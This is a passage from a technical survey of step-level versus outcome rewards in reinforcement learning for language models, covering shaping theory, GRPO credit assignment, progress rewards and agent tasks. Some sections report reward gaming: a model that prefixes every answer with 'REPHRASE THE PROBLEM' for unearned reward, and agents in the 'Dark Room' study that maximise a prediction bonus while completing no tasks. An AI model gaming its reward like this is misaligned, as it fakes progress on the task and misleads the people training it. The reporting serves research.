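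A good potential can still speed up training considerably. If $\Phi(s)$ is the reward that the best policy would earn from $s$ onwards, the best action is always the one with the highest immediate shaped reward, so the learner need not look ahead. Wiewiora (2011) shows that, for algorithms that store an estimated value for each action, adding potential-based bonuses produces the same updates as raising the initial estimates by the potential. Müller and Kudenko (2025) add that the benefit of shaping depends on the learner's initial estimates, and that shifting the potential can increase this benefit.

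PPO and GRPO store no such estimates, but the effect of shaping on their policy gradient is just as simple. Suppose each token receives credit for all shaped rewards from that token onwards. By the same cancellation, that credit is $R(x,y) - \Phi(s_t)$. The potential $\Phi(s_t)$ depends only on the text before the token, so it acts as a baseline, and subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged. Under these conditions, shaping preserves the best policy and changes only the noise in the updates.

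### The same result with a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the best policy is the base model reweighted by $e^{R/\beta}$. To derive this, write that policy out in full:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives $R = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{base}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this for the reward turns the penalised objective for one prompt into

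$$J_\beta = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The model cannot affect the first term, and the second is zero only when the model equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only best policy. If a bonus adds the same total $c$ to every response, the factor $e^{c/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z(x)$ and cancels. A bonus that differs between two responses by $d$ multiplies their odds by $e^{d/\beta}$.

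GRPO departs from this formula because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that for a reward of 1 or 0, its average update raises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, where $p$ is the chance of success. With the penalty in the loss, the exponent becomes $R/\big(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)$, which is twice $R/\beta$ at $p = 0.5$ and about ten times $R/\beta$ at $p = 0.01$. All correct responses still gain by the same factor, and a constant bonus still cancels.

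In the earlier example of two styles, A took three steps and was right 60% of the time, while B took nine steps and was right 50% of the time. Let $\Phi$ be the current chance of success. It rises by 0.07 when a response commits to style A and falls by 0.03 when it commits to style B. Later steps don't change $\Phi$ on average, so B's six extra steps earn no extra reward on average. The best mix of styles is therefore the same as before, and A still takes over almost completely at $\beta = 0.01$.

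On this view, however, good step scores would make the model lose its second style sooner. With outcome rewards alone, it takes about 460 rollouts before the ten-point gap in accuracy is twice its standard error. If each token instead receives its own change in $\Phi$, the tokens that determine the style get the right credit in every rollout.

### Whether step data contain more information

Shaping adds a bonus to an outcome reward that the learner already has. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares a learner that sees the reward of every step with one that sees only the total. Both learn from a fixed set of rollouts that some policy $\pi_{\mathrm{off}}$ produced.

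The learner with totals can fit a step-reward model whose scores add up to the observed totals as closely as possible. It then fills in the missing step rewards and runs any algorithm that expects them. How well this works depends on coverage, meaning how often the data contain the steps that a new policy $\pi$ would take:

$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{off}}) = \max_h \sup_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{off}}}_h(s,a)}$$

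Here $d^\pi_h(s,a)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the new policy takes some step 20 times as often as it appears in the data, the coefficient is at least 20.

Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's true expected reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the value that the fitted model predicts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

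$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of rollouts and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward models. Four times as many rollouts halve the error. If coverage stays the same, twice as many steps require eight times as many rollouts, which is a polynomial cost and not an exponential one. Algorithms that learn from step rewards also depend on $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$, so the learner with totals pays at most an additional factor that is polynomial in length.

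This is surprising because errors can cancel in a total. A fitted model might overrate the opening of a solution by 0.3 and underrate the ending by 0.3. But if many rollouts reach the same state by different routes and then continue in different ways, openings are paired with different endings, and errors that vary from one route to another show up in the totals.

Such crossings are rare in language models, because the state is the whole text so far. Suppose the data come from choosing at random between two options ten times, and a new policy always takes the first option. The coverage coefficient is 2 if the state keeps no record of earlier choices, but $2^{10}$, or 1,024, if it records every choice, as text does. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that for models that write token by token, coverage of steps reduces to coverage of whole responses. Step data have the same poor coverage, so the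 comparison between the two learners still holds, but the guarantee is weak for long responses. It also applies only to data collected in advance. For a model that must find good answers through its own sampling, other theoretical work reports an exponential gap.

### Why advantages are sound step rewards

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy $\mu$ is a valid step reward, even if $\mu$ is much weaker than the model in training. The reason is an identity that holds for every policy $\pi$:

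$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\right] = J(\pi) - J(\mu)$$

Since $J(\mu)$ is a constant, the policy that collects the most advantage also collects the most true reward. For text, this is the shaping theorem again, with $\Phi(s)$ equal to the expected reward from $s$ onwards under $\mu$.

The same does not hold for $\mu$'s Q-function, which scores a step by $\mu$'s expected reward after taking it. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which the policy that maximises summed Q-values falls at least 1/3 short of the best possible reward. A two-step example shows how this can happen. Suppose $\mu$ chooses a safe path with an expected reward of 2/3. It would fail on the bold path, so the first step on that path has a Q-value of 0, even though a better second step would succeed every time.

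| Path | Q after step 1 | Q after the best step 2 | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2/3 + 1 = 1/3 | 1 |
| Safe | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2/3 |

Summing Q-values counts the same chance of success twice on the safe path. Summing advantages counts only changes in that chance, so the bold path scores higher. In the two-style example, summed Q-values average 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for style A and 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 for style B, which favours the longer and less accurate style. Monte Carlo labels like Math-Shepherd's estimate a Q-function, so they are safe to sum only after subtracting the value of the previous state from each one.

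### Step credit inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that ordinary GRPO already scores steps. Suppose $m$ rollouts in a group begin with the same words. The direction that makes a shared token more likely is the same in all of them, so only the sum of their advantages matters. That sum is

$$m \cdot \frac{\text{mean reward of these } m \text{ rollouts} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

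The update is therefore the same as if each shared opening had its own score, equal to the average reward of the rollouts that continue from it. This is a Monte Carlo step score. The proof consists of regrouping the terms of the loss by shared opening. It assumes that the loss averages over all tokens in the group and that training makes one update per batch, so clipping has no effect.

In training runs with a 1.5B model, all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts included at least two with a shared opening, as did all 1,100 groups of 36. These figures overstate the amount of step credit, because two rollouts count even if they share only the first word. The overlap also grew as accuracy levelled off, so the hidden step scores covered the most text when the samples were most alike. The equivalence redescribes the same update and gives the model no additional information.

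Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in the factor $m$. In their example, six rollouts earn 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0, 0 and 0.5, and the best one shares its opening with the two that earn nothing. The three average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so each token of the shared opening has an advantage of −0.22, and it counts three times. Training thus makes the opening of the best rollout less likely. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number $m_{i,t}$ of rollouts that share the text up to and including that token:

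$$\frac{1}{\sum_i T_i}\sum_i\sum_{t}\frac{\rho_{i,t}A_i - D_{i,t}}{m_{i,t}}$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of rollout $i$, and $D_{i,t}$ is the token's KL penalty. Whether the factor is a flaw is debatable, because openings that the model frequently writes have more effect on its average reward, and the policy gradient gives them more weight for that reason. Dividing by $m_{i,t}$ gives rarer continuations more weight in the gradient relative to their effect on the average reward.

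To test the correction, Sullivan and Koller had a small model choose left or right four times. One path earned a reward of 1, other paths that began the same way earned a penalty, and all the rest earned 0.7. When the shared opening was one step long and the penalty was −1, models trained with GRPO wrote the best path 0% of the time at the end of training, compared with 75% for λ-GRPO, averaged over five runs. The GRPO models had produced that path early in training but later stopped.

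The 1.5B model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 51.8% before training, 48.4% after GRPO, and 55.8% after λ-GRPO. With a KL penalty, it was 53.9% after GRPO and 57.4% after λ-GRPO. A 1B Llama model gained 1.6 points without the penalty and lost 0.2 points with it. Averaged over the four comparisons, λ-GRPO's best validation accuracy was more than 10% higher than GRPO's and took less than half as many steps to reach. The benchmark gains are less certain, because one of the benchmarks has a standard error of about nine points.

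### Better credit from outcomes alone

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates step credit more directly, by sampling, and needs no step labels. After each step of a rollout, the current model generates $K$ completions, usually nine. The share that are correct estimates the value of that state, and the advantage of a step is the change in this estimate. The average update is correct for any $K$, even 1, but larger values reduce the noise.

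VinePPO replaces PPO's value network, which identified the best of five sampled next steps at a rate near chance for most of training. VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy on MATH in a ninth of the updates for a 1.1B model and slightly more than a third for a 7B model. The additional sampling made each update slower, taking up to five times as long for the smaller model, but the total time to reach that accuracy still fell by a factor of 3 for the 1.1B model and 1.5 for the 7B model.

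VinePPO also finished with higher test accuracy than PPO on both MATH and GSM8K. Both methods had the same reward, and therefore the same optimal policy, so better credit assignment raised the accuracy reached in a run of fixed length. This is consistent with the theorem but contradicts the claim that credit assignment affects only speed. It also shows that step-level credit can improve results without any new judgment about what makes a step good.

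Outcome rewards can teach a model to judge individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) introduces TIPS, a method in which a model checks a solution in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the final answer is right. GRPO rewards only that prediction.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, and its score balances performance on faulty and fault-free solutions. TIPS raised a 4B Qwen model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 by training it on 3,200 solutions, each with a single right-or-wrong label. A 72B PRM trained on step labels scored 78.3.

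Fan and colleagues explain the effect with a bound from information theory. Let $Z$ be the written check, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ the true outcome and $M$ what the model has computed before it starts writing. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid M) \;\ge\; H(D\mid M) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,M)$$

The left side is the information about the steps that the written check adds. The right side is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the model's error rate $P_e$, minus the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the step labels were known. If the outcome starts as a coin flip (1 bit), the error rate is 5% (0.29 bits) and the last term is 0.2 bits, the check must contain at least 0.51 bits about the steps. The bound becomes trivial if the model can guess the outcome without checking, or if valid steps do not determine the outcome. On tasks for AI agents,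 where a single step often determines less of the outcome, the same model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first error. The bound and these results apply to a model that judges solutions, and they do not imply that a model rewarded for solving problems takes sounder steps.

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trains a reward model on preferences between whole responses, and adds terms that pull its score at each token towards its final score. The changes in score from token to token then add up to the final score, so the model supplies a potential without any step labels. Using it as PPO's value network as well reduced memory use by 27% and time per training step by 19%, and the resulting language model was equally good. The reward model was much worse than TIPS at judging steps, scoring 44.9 on ProcessBench.

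### Where the guarantee ends

Papers that apply the theorem to language models often claim less than it promises. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, says its step signal changes "how fast" and "where" credit flows. It does not claim the theorem's full guarantee, because GRPO normalises the signal and the potential is only an estimate. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses potential-based shaping as a model of good step credit, since the true value function is unknown.

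Even exact shaping guarantees only that the set of optimal policies stays the same. Without a KL penalty, this set usually contains many policies, some of which produce much more varied outputs than others. Preserving the set does not determine which policy a run approaches, and a run may reach none of them, as happened with GRPO in the left-or-right test. Step rewards could therefore affect variety without contradicting the theorem, especially in the many runs that omit the penalty.

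Many step rewards are also not potential-based. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses per step can favour longer attempts. In the two-style example, a bonus of 0.02 for each step gives style A 0.06 and style B 0.18, which turns A's lead of 0.10 into a deficit of 0.02. At $\beta = 0.01$, the best policy then writes about 94% of its responses in style B, the less accurate one. One way to stop bonuses from accumulating is to reward the differences between successive scores, as the Delta rule does.

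The guarantee can also fail when an algorithm uses only the immediate change in potential as a token's advantage. The immediate change is the exact advantage if the potential is the current model's own chance of success, which VinePPO estimates, but it can mislead if the potential comes from another model. Suppose a helper model completes a problem 50% of the time by algebra and 30% by geometry, while the model in training could learn to succeed 60% and 90% of the time, respectively. The immediate change in the helper's potential always favours the first step towards algebra. The sum of all later changes would include the trained model's own progress and favour geometry.

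Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, add a PRM's step score directly to the GRPO advantage, giving more weight to the tokens that influenced the score most, which is not potential-based shaping. Their method matched the best accuracy of outcome-only training in a quarter to a third of the steps, and its final accuracy was higher. A 7B Qwen mathematics model averaged 53.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for ordinary GRPO. This is evidence that step rewards can do more than speed up training within runs of 500 to 1,000 steps. But the PRM also added knowledge from its own training, and longer outcome-only runs might have narrowed the gap.

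Normalising scores step by step can do more damage. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form. Success earned 10, and a small bonus rewarded improvements in the agent's predictions of what it would observe next. The bonuses telescoped to at most 0.1 over a whole attempt. But GRPO's standard deviation came from a pool of up to 200 single steps, and when every attempt in a group failed, the bonuses were the main difference between those steps. If $b_i$ is the change in prediction score at step $i$ and $c$ the weight of the bonus, normalisation gives

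$$\frac{c\,b_i - c\,\bar b}{c\,\sigma_b} = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{\sigma_b}$$

The bonus's weight cancels out, so a small bonus has as much influence as a large one. At all three model sizes, the agents ended up predicting every observation correctly and completing no tasks. Reducing the weight from 0.1 to 0.01 did not prevent this.

The collapse does not contradict the theorem, because the bonus depended on the agent's own predictions and so was not a true potential. The collapse did, however, depend on the normalisation. When Wang subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, the 4B model succeeded on 51.6% of tasks with the bonus and 52.6% without it. With the bonus, its success rate rose about 20 training steps earlier, although this comparison rests on one run of each kind.

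## The view that step rewards reach answers outcome rewards cannot

The shaping theorem compares the best policies under two rewards, but training may never find the best policy. When none of a model's rollouts solves a problem, the outcome reward provides no learning signal, but a step reward can still be positive for good early steps. On this view, step rewards let a model learn to solve problems that it could not, in practice, learn to solve from outcome rewards. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) proves a version of this claim for a simplified language model.

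### A simplified language model

The model writes responses of exactly $N$ tokens from a vocabulary of $k$. A fixed function $\phi$ turns the prompt, the text so far and a candidate next token into a vector of length at most 1. Training changes only a list of weights $w$:

$$p_w(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) = \frac{\exp\langle w, \phi(x, y_{<i}, y_i)\rangle}{\sum_{y'} \exp\langle w, \phi(x, y_{<i}, y')\rangle}$$

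This is like freezing every layer of a real model except the last. Each prompt $x$ has one correct response $y^*(x)$. The outcome reward is 1 for that response and 0 for any other.

The main assumption is that good weights exist. Some weight vector $w^*$ of length 1 must score the correct next token higher than every alternative $y$ by at least a margin $\gamma$, provided that all earlier tokens are correct:

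$$\langle w^*, \phi(x, y^*_{<i}, y^*_i)\rangle \ge \langle w^*, \phi(x, y^*_{<i}, y)\rangle + \gamma$$

The model can therefore represent a solution to every prompt, and the question is how much feedback it needs to learn one. The base model proposes responses, and training uses the simplest policy gradient, which makes a sampled response more likely if it earns a reward and otherwise leaves the model unchanged.

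### The base-model barrier

A base model $q$ may give the correct response a high probability on some prompts and almost none on others. The likelihood quantile describes the hard end of this range:

$$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon) = \sup\{\alpha : P_x(q(y^*(x) \mid x) \le \alpha) \le \varepsilon\}$$

$\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)$ is roughly the base model's chance of success on the easiest prompt among the hardest fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. Suppose the chance is at least 5% on 90% of prompts and $10^{-15}$ on the rest. Then $\mathcal{Q}_q(0.2)$ is at least 5%, but $\mathcal{Q}_q(0.05)$ is $10^{-15}$.

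To bring the average error down to $\varepsilon$, the best outcome-reward algorithm in the paper needs about

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\min\left\{\frac{1}{\mathcal{Q}_q(\varepsilon)},\, k^N\right\} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward queries, leaving out logarithmic factors. A reward query is one request to the checker. In the example, an error of 20% is cheap to reach, while an error of 5% could take around $10^{15}$ queries. Outcome rewards quickly improve the model on prompts that it sometimes gets right, and then progress nearly stops. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base-model barrier.

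They also prove that no other algorithm with the same base model and outcome rewards can do much better in the worst case. Better pretraining does not remove the barrier. With fewer than about $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ labelled examples, the worst-case quantile is no higher than $k^{-N}$, the success rate of random guessing. With well over that number, supervised training alone reduces the error to about $\varepsilon$.

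### Checking every prefix

Now suppose that a checker reports after each token whether the text so far matches the start of the correct response. What matters then is the token-level likelihood quantile. Its definition is the same, except that it replaces the probability of the whole response with

$$\min_i\, q(y^*_i \mid x, y^*_{<i}),$$

the base model's probability for the correct next token at its weakest position. For a model that guesses at random, this is $1/k$ for a response of any length. The number of queries becomes

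$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(N \min\left\{\frac{1}{\mathcal{Q}^{\mathrm{TL}}_q(\varepsilon)},\, k\right\} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

In the worst case, the leading term in the number of queries falls from $k^N$ to $Nk$. With $k = 10$ and $N = 20$, it falls from $10^{20}$ to 200. At a million queries per second, $10^{20}$ queries would take about three million years.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the base model. The table shows the average number of queries needed to find a correct 20-token response if the base model gives every correct next token the same probability.

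| Probability of each correct token | Checking whole responses | Checking after each token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10^{20}$ | 200 |
| 0.5 | about 1,050,000 | 40 |
| 0.9 | about 8 | about 22 |

In the last row, outcome rewards need fewer queries, although each query requires a full response. The barrier therefore matters for long responses with steps the base model finds hard, but matters little for problems the model already solves occasionally.

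### What the experiments found

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested the theory on an artificial task with 128-token responses and a vocabulary of 32. The prompts clustered around 32 centres, and after supervised training the base model gave the correct response a probability below $10^{-12}$ at four of them. They then ran 4,000 steps of policy gradient training with 1,024 responses per step.

Under outcome rewards, the probability of the correct response stayed near zero at all four centres, and the overall test error levelled off. Under step rewards, the average probability across the four centres rose and the test error kept falling. The outcome-reward result is unsurprising because each centre came up about 128,000 times in the training run, and at the starting probabilities, fewer than one in seven million such runs would produce a correct response at a given centre.

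In this experiment, the model wrote its own responses and received rewards for the tokens before its first mistake. Correct openings became more common, which gave the model more chances to find the next correct token. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) also rewards correct openings, and compares how many samples dense and sparse rewards need in a tree of choices. An outcome-only learner in that tree is rewarded only if every choice is right. The experiment supports this mechanism, but its result is an average over only four hard centres, so it is closer to an illustration than a test.

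The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu sampled 64 answers to each of 500 MATH problems from Qwen3-8B-Base and from Qwen3-8B, which had further training for reasoning. Qwen3-8B had the higher likelihood quantile at large $\varepsilon$, but when $\varepsilon$ was below some threshold, the quantile was zero for both models. They take this to suggest that the further training did not extend the model's reach.

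However, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails in all 64 attempts about half the time. The quantiles also don't show whether the two models failed on the same problems. Qwen3-8B's further training doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards. In the rewriting game of Abdulsalam and colleagues, outcome rewards did extend the range of problems the model could solve, and there it could practise on shorter problems with the same rules. A worst-case bound must also cover problems where practising on one doesn't help with another.

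### How much of the gain comes from search

The algorithm in the theorem scores the model's own responses and also builds new ones. It first lets the model write a complete response. If that response is wrong, the algorithm builds a new one from the start, drawing each token from an even mixture of the base model and random guessing. If the checker rejects a token, the algorithm draws again at the same position, up to a limit. For random guessing with $k = 10$ and $N = 20$, the limit is 80 draws per position.

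This search nearly always finds the correct response. Every token then has a reward of 1, and the update is the same as in supervised training on the right answer. Even without a model, one could use the checker to find the answer by trying all ten tokens at each of the 20 positions. Part of the theorem's gain therefore comes from search during sampling, and a training run that only adds step scores to ordinary rollouts does not get that part.

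The same exponential gap exists without any training. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study how to sample from a reweighted base model $\pi^*$ with a fixed scorer. Sampling whole responses and rejecting bad ones takes time proportional to

$$\max_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)}$$

With exact step values, the amount of training needed depends on the largest such ratio for a single token, multiplied by the response length. The single-token ratio can be 2 when the ratio for a whole response of $N$ tokens is $2^N$.

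The other strong assumption is that the checker is perfect. Suppose a model guesses among ten tokens, one of which is right, and the checker accepts 1% of the wrong guesses. About 8% of accepted tokens are wrong, so only about 18% of 20-token responses are entirely right. Rohatgi and colleagues show that small errors in a scorer can add up over a long response. In one of their examples, the scorer gives slightly too high a score to any text that ends in a particular letter. The sampler then picks that letter too often at every position, and its outputs drift further from the intended distribution as they get longer, even though each one is still valid.

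In another example, the scorer reacts one token late, so it gives no guidance on the current choice. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a sampler that can use this late feedback by deleting recent tokens and trying again. They prove that, for a broad class of scorer errors, the sampler's accuracy does not get worse as the output gets longer.

Formal proof is the closest practical case to having a perfect checker, because the program Lean can verify each step. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, step credit raised one model's pass@64 on the MiniF2F benchmark by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for ordinary GRPO. This is far from an exponential gain. One likely reason is that Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it leads towards a proof. The checker in the theorem confirms both, because only one response is correct.

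### Why outcome data can still be enough

Jia and colleagues found that learning from total rewards is at most polynomially harder than learning from step rewards. This is compatible with an exponential base-model barrier because their bound is on how much data a learner needs if the data already cover what a good policy would do, while the barrier is on how many queries are needed to find a correct answer at all. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe the barrier as computational rather than statistical.

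Suppose a fixed dataset contains 1,000 random responses to one prompt, again with $k = 10$ and $N = 20$. About 100 have the right first token, ten have the first two right, and one has the first three right. From these data, a learner could identify about three tokens of the answer with step labels and almost certainly none with outcome labels. Neither kind of label would be enough to find the rest. In Jia's bound, this difficulty appears as a coverage coefficient of $10^{20}$. Step labels give the exponential saving only if the learner can return to a correct opening and sample from there, or train until it reaches that opening more often.

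### Progress under a second model

Most tasks have no perfect checker, and many solutions may be correct. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, estimate instead how much each step helps. They use a second policy $\mu$, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from any point. The progress of a step $a_h$ from state $s_h$ is the resulting change in the prover's chance of success, which is the prover's advantage, $A^\mu(s_h, a_h)$. For the model in training, $\pi$, the combined reward of a step is

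$$Q^\pi(s_h, a_h) + \alpha A^\mu(s_h, a_h),$$

where $Q^\pi$ is the model's own chance of success after the step and $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress. If the model always fails from some point, $Q^\pi$ is zero there. But if a step raises the prover's chance from 0.2 to 0.5, it still earns 0.9 with $\alpha = 3$. Because each step counts only its own progress, the prover's preferences can influence which solutions training favours, as with the helper model that was better at algebra.

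The prover has to differ from the model in training. If $\mu = \pi$, the extra term changes the size of the average update but not its direction. A very weak prover fails after every step, good or bad, so progress is always near zero. A very strong prover succeeds after nearly every step, even a bad one, and progress is again near zero. Setlur and colleagues put this into a lower bound. For a small learning rate $\eta$ and $\alpha = 1$, one update improves the model by at least a constant times

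$$\eta\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi}\big(A^\mu(s,a)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[A^\mu(s,a)\,A^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big]$$

The variance is large when the prover's values differ widely across the steps that the model might take. The second term is negative when the prover's values are higher for steps that are bad for the model. The bound assumes exact values for every possible step.

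One way to obtain a suitable prover is to give the model itself $K$ attempts and count a success if any of them is right. Its chance of success after a step is then $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$. Suppose the model succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 20% of the time after another:

| Attempts $K$ | Success after first step | Success after second step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
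| 4 | 19% | 59% | 40 points |
| 32 | 81% | 99.9% | 19 points |
| 128 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 points |

When Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide search with a 2-billion-parameter model from Google's open Gemma family, provers with 4 attempts also worked best, and those with 2 or 32 helped less.

The team first tested training on an artificial task, in which a small network had to produce a hidden run of five tokens within a sequence of ten. With a prover of moderate strength, the network reached 100% accuracy in 350 iterations, while training on outcomes alone was ineffective. Only a limited range of prover strengths helped. These experiments used nearly exact step values.

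For mathematics, the team trained process advantage verifiers (PAVs), models that predict the prover's progress at each step, and used the combined reward to train 2B and 9B Gemma models. Both models finished more than 7% above the outcome-only runs in test accuracy and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. They also solved substantially more of the problems that the fine-tuned models had failed in all 256 attempts. The best prover for both was the 2B model from before reinforcement learning, which the models being trained soon surpassed.

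These gains were unusually large in 2024, since earlier step rewards had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. The claimed sixfold efficiency is based only on the samples drawn during reinforcement learning. Training each verifier took about 6 million more completions, roughly 20 for each of more than 300,000 partial solutions, whereas the reinforcement learning run for the 2B model used 320,000 responses.

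The form of the reward also mattered. When the team added the prover's chance of success, $Q^\mu$, instead of the change in that chance, the model began every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". That step left the prover's chance unchanged, so it would have earned no progress reward, but it earned a positive $Q^\mu$.

### Later tests of progress rewards

Progress rewards still depend on the prover succeeding at least some of the time. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested them, along with VinePPO, on a task the model never solved. The prover never solved it either, so every step had an advantage of zero and gave the model nothing to learn from. The paper also reports that useful provers were hard to find, and suggests that those tested were not matched closely enough to the model being trained. In terms of the base-model barrier, a prover helps only if it can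 succeed from points the model reaches.

Methods that estimate step values from the model's own completions have since produced smaller gains in mathematics. *Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two of these methods with GRPO on a 7B model that could already reason well. TreeRL samples new continuations from points within a response, and AttnRL, the paper's own method, chooses these points by how strongly later text attends to them. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 66.3% with GRPO, 66.9% with TreeRL and 68.7% with AttnRL. AttnRL also draws more samples for hard problems, so step credit may explain only part of its lead. Setlur's argument predicts small gains when a model acts as its own prover. The 7B model also solved many of the problems before this training, so the barrier would have affected only the hardest ones.

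### Credit for each turn of a long task

An AI agent may search, open documents or run code dozens of times before anyone checks its answer. It may therefore rarely complete the whole task successfully, even if it handles most steps well. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long agent tasks, finds that an outcome reward becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer.

Problems that an agent never solves can also do harm. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured separately how much the reward and the regularisation terms, such as the KL penalty, contributed to each update. When all attempts at a prompt scored about the same, the reward's contribution shrank but that of regularisation did not, so the updates pushed the agent in directions unrelated to the task. Training only on prompts with varied rewards improved performance. But with an outcome reward, this filter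 also removes every problem that the agent never solves, which is where step rewards could help most.

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, gave search agents credit for each turn. A frozen copy of the initial model measures how predictable the known correct answer is after each tool call. If $\bar\ell_k$ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, the remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + 0.1$, and the next call earns

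$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Suppose a document raises the average log-probability of the answer from −3 to −1.5. The call that opened it earns $\log(3.1/1.6)$, or about 0.66. A search that finds nothing new earns about zero. The credits telescope, so an agent cannot increase its total by adding useless calls. Like a prover, the frozen copy measures progress from outside the model being trained. But it can give credit even if every rollout fails, because the answer can still become more predictable.

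A search often helps only after the agent opens one of the results, so TRACE spreads credit over three consecutive calls. As a result, the credits no longer telescope exactly. The training update adds a small amount of the turn credit to the usual GRPO advantage.

The team trained two Qwen3 models on artificial questions that required following a chain of several documents, allowing up to 60 tool turns per attempt. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches over a fixed collection of documents. GSPO and GiGRPO are variants of GRPO.

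| Training | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| GRPO | 30.0% | 36.4% |
| GSPO | 29.7% | 39.7% |
| GiGRPO | 27.7% | 33.0% |
| TRACE | 35.6% | 42.6% |

TRACE also improved earlier in training and levelled off at a higher accuracy. This is good evidence that turn credit helps on long tasks, although the comparisons rest on single runs. It is weaker evidence that outcome rewards cannot reach some answers, because outcome rewards alone had already raised the 4B model from 7.2% to 30.0%. More turn credit was not always better. Accuracy was 31.1% with the largest weight tested and 28.9% with the longest look-ahead, the latter slightly below GRPO. TRACE also requires a short, known answer for every training question.

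*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts the balance between whole-attempt credit and step credit at each decision, giving step credit more weight where the agent's response was improbable. On household tasks and simulated online shopping, with 1.5B and 7B models, this produced the highest average success rates among the methods compared.

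A program verifier can give partial credit without a second model. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), agents write code together with the annotations needed to prove it correct, and the verifier counts how many of the required proofs succeed. The paper compares a reward that gives credit for partial success with one that is 1 only if the whole program passes, keeping the environment, training length and number of attempts the same.

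| Task | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 71.0% | 93.5% |
| Repairing annotations | 75.2% | 76.7% |

The paper attributes the large gap in the first row to groups in which every attempt fails, because partial credit still ranks those attempts. Supervised training on the benchmark's own solutions did worse than no training on both tasks, so the agents seem to have learned something from their own failures that they did not learn from finished proofs. The reward is based on whole attempts, not individual steps, which suggests that much of the benefit of step rewards on hard tasks could come from any reliable measure of partial success.

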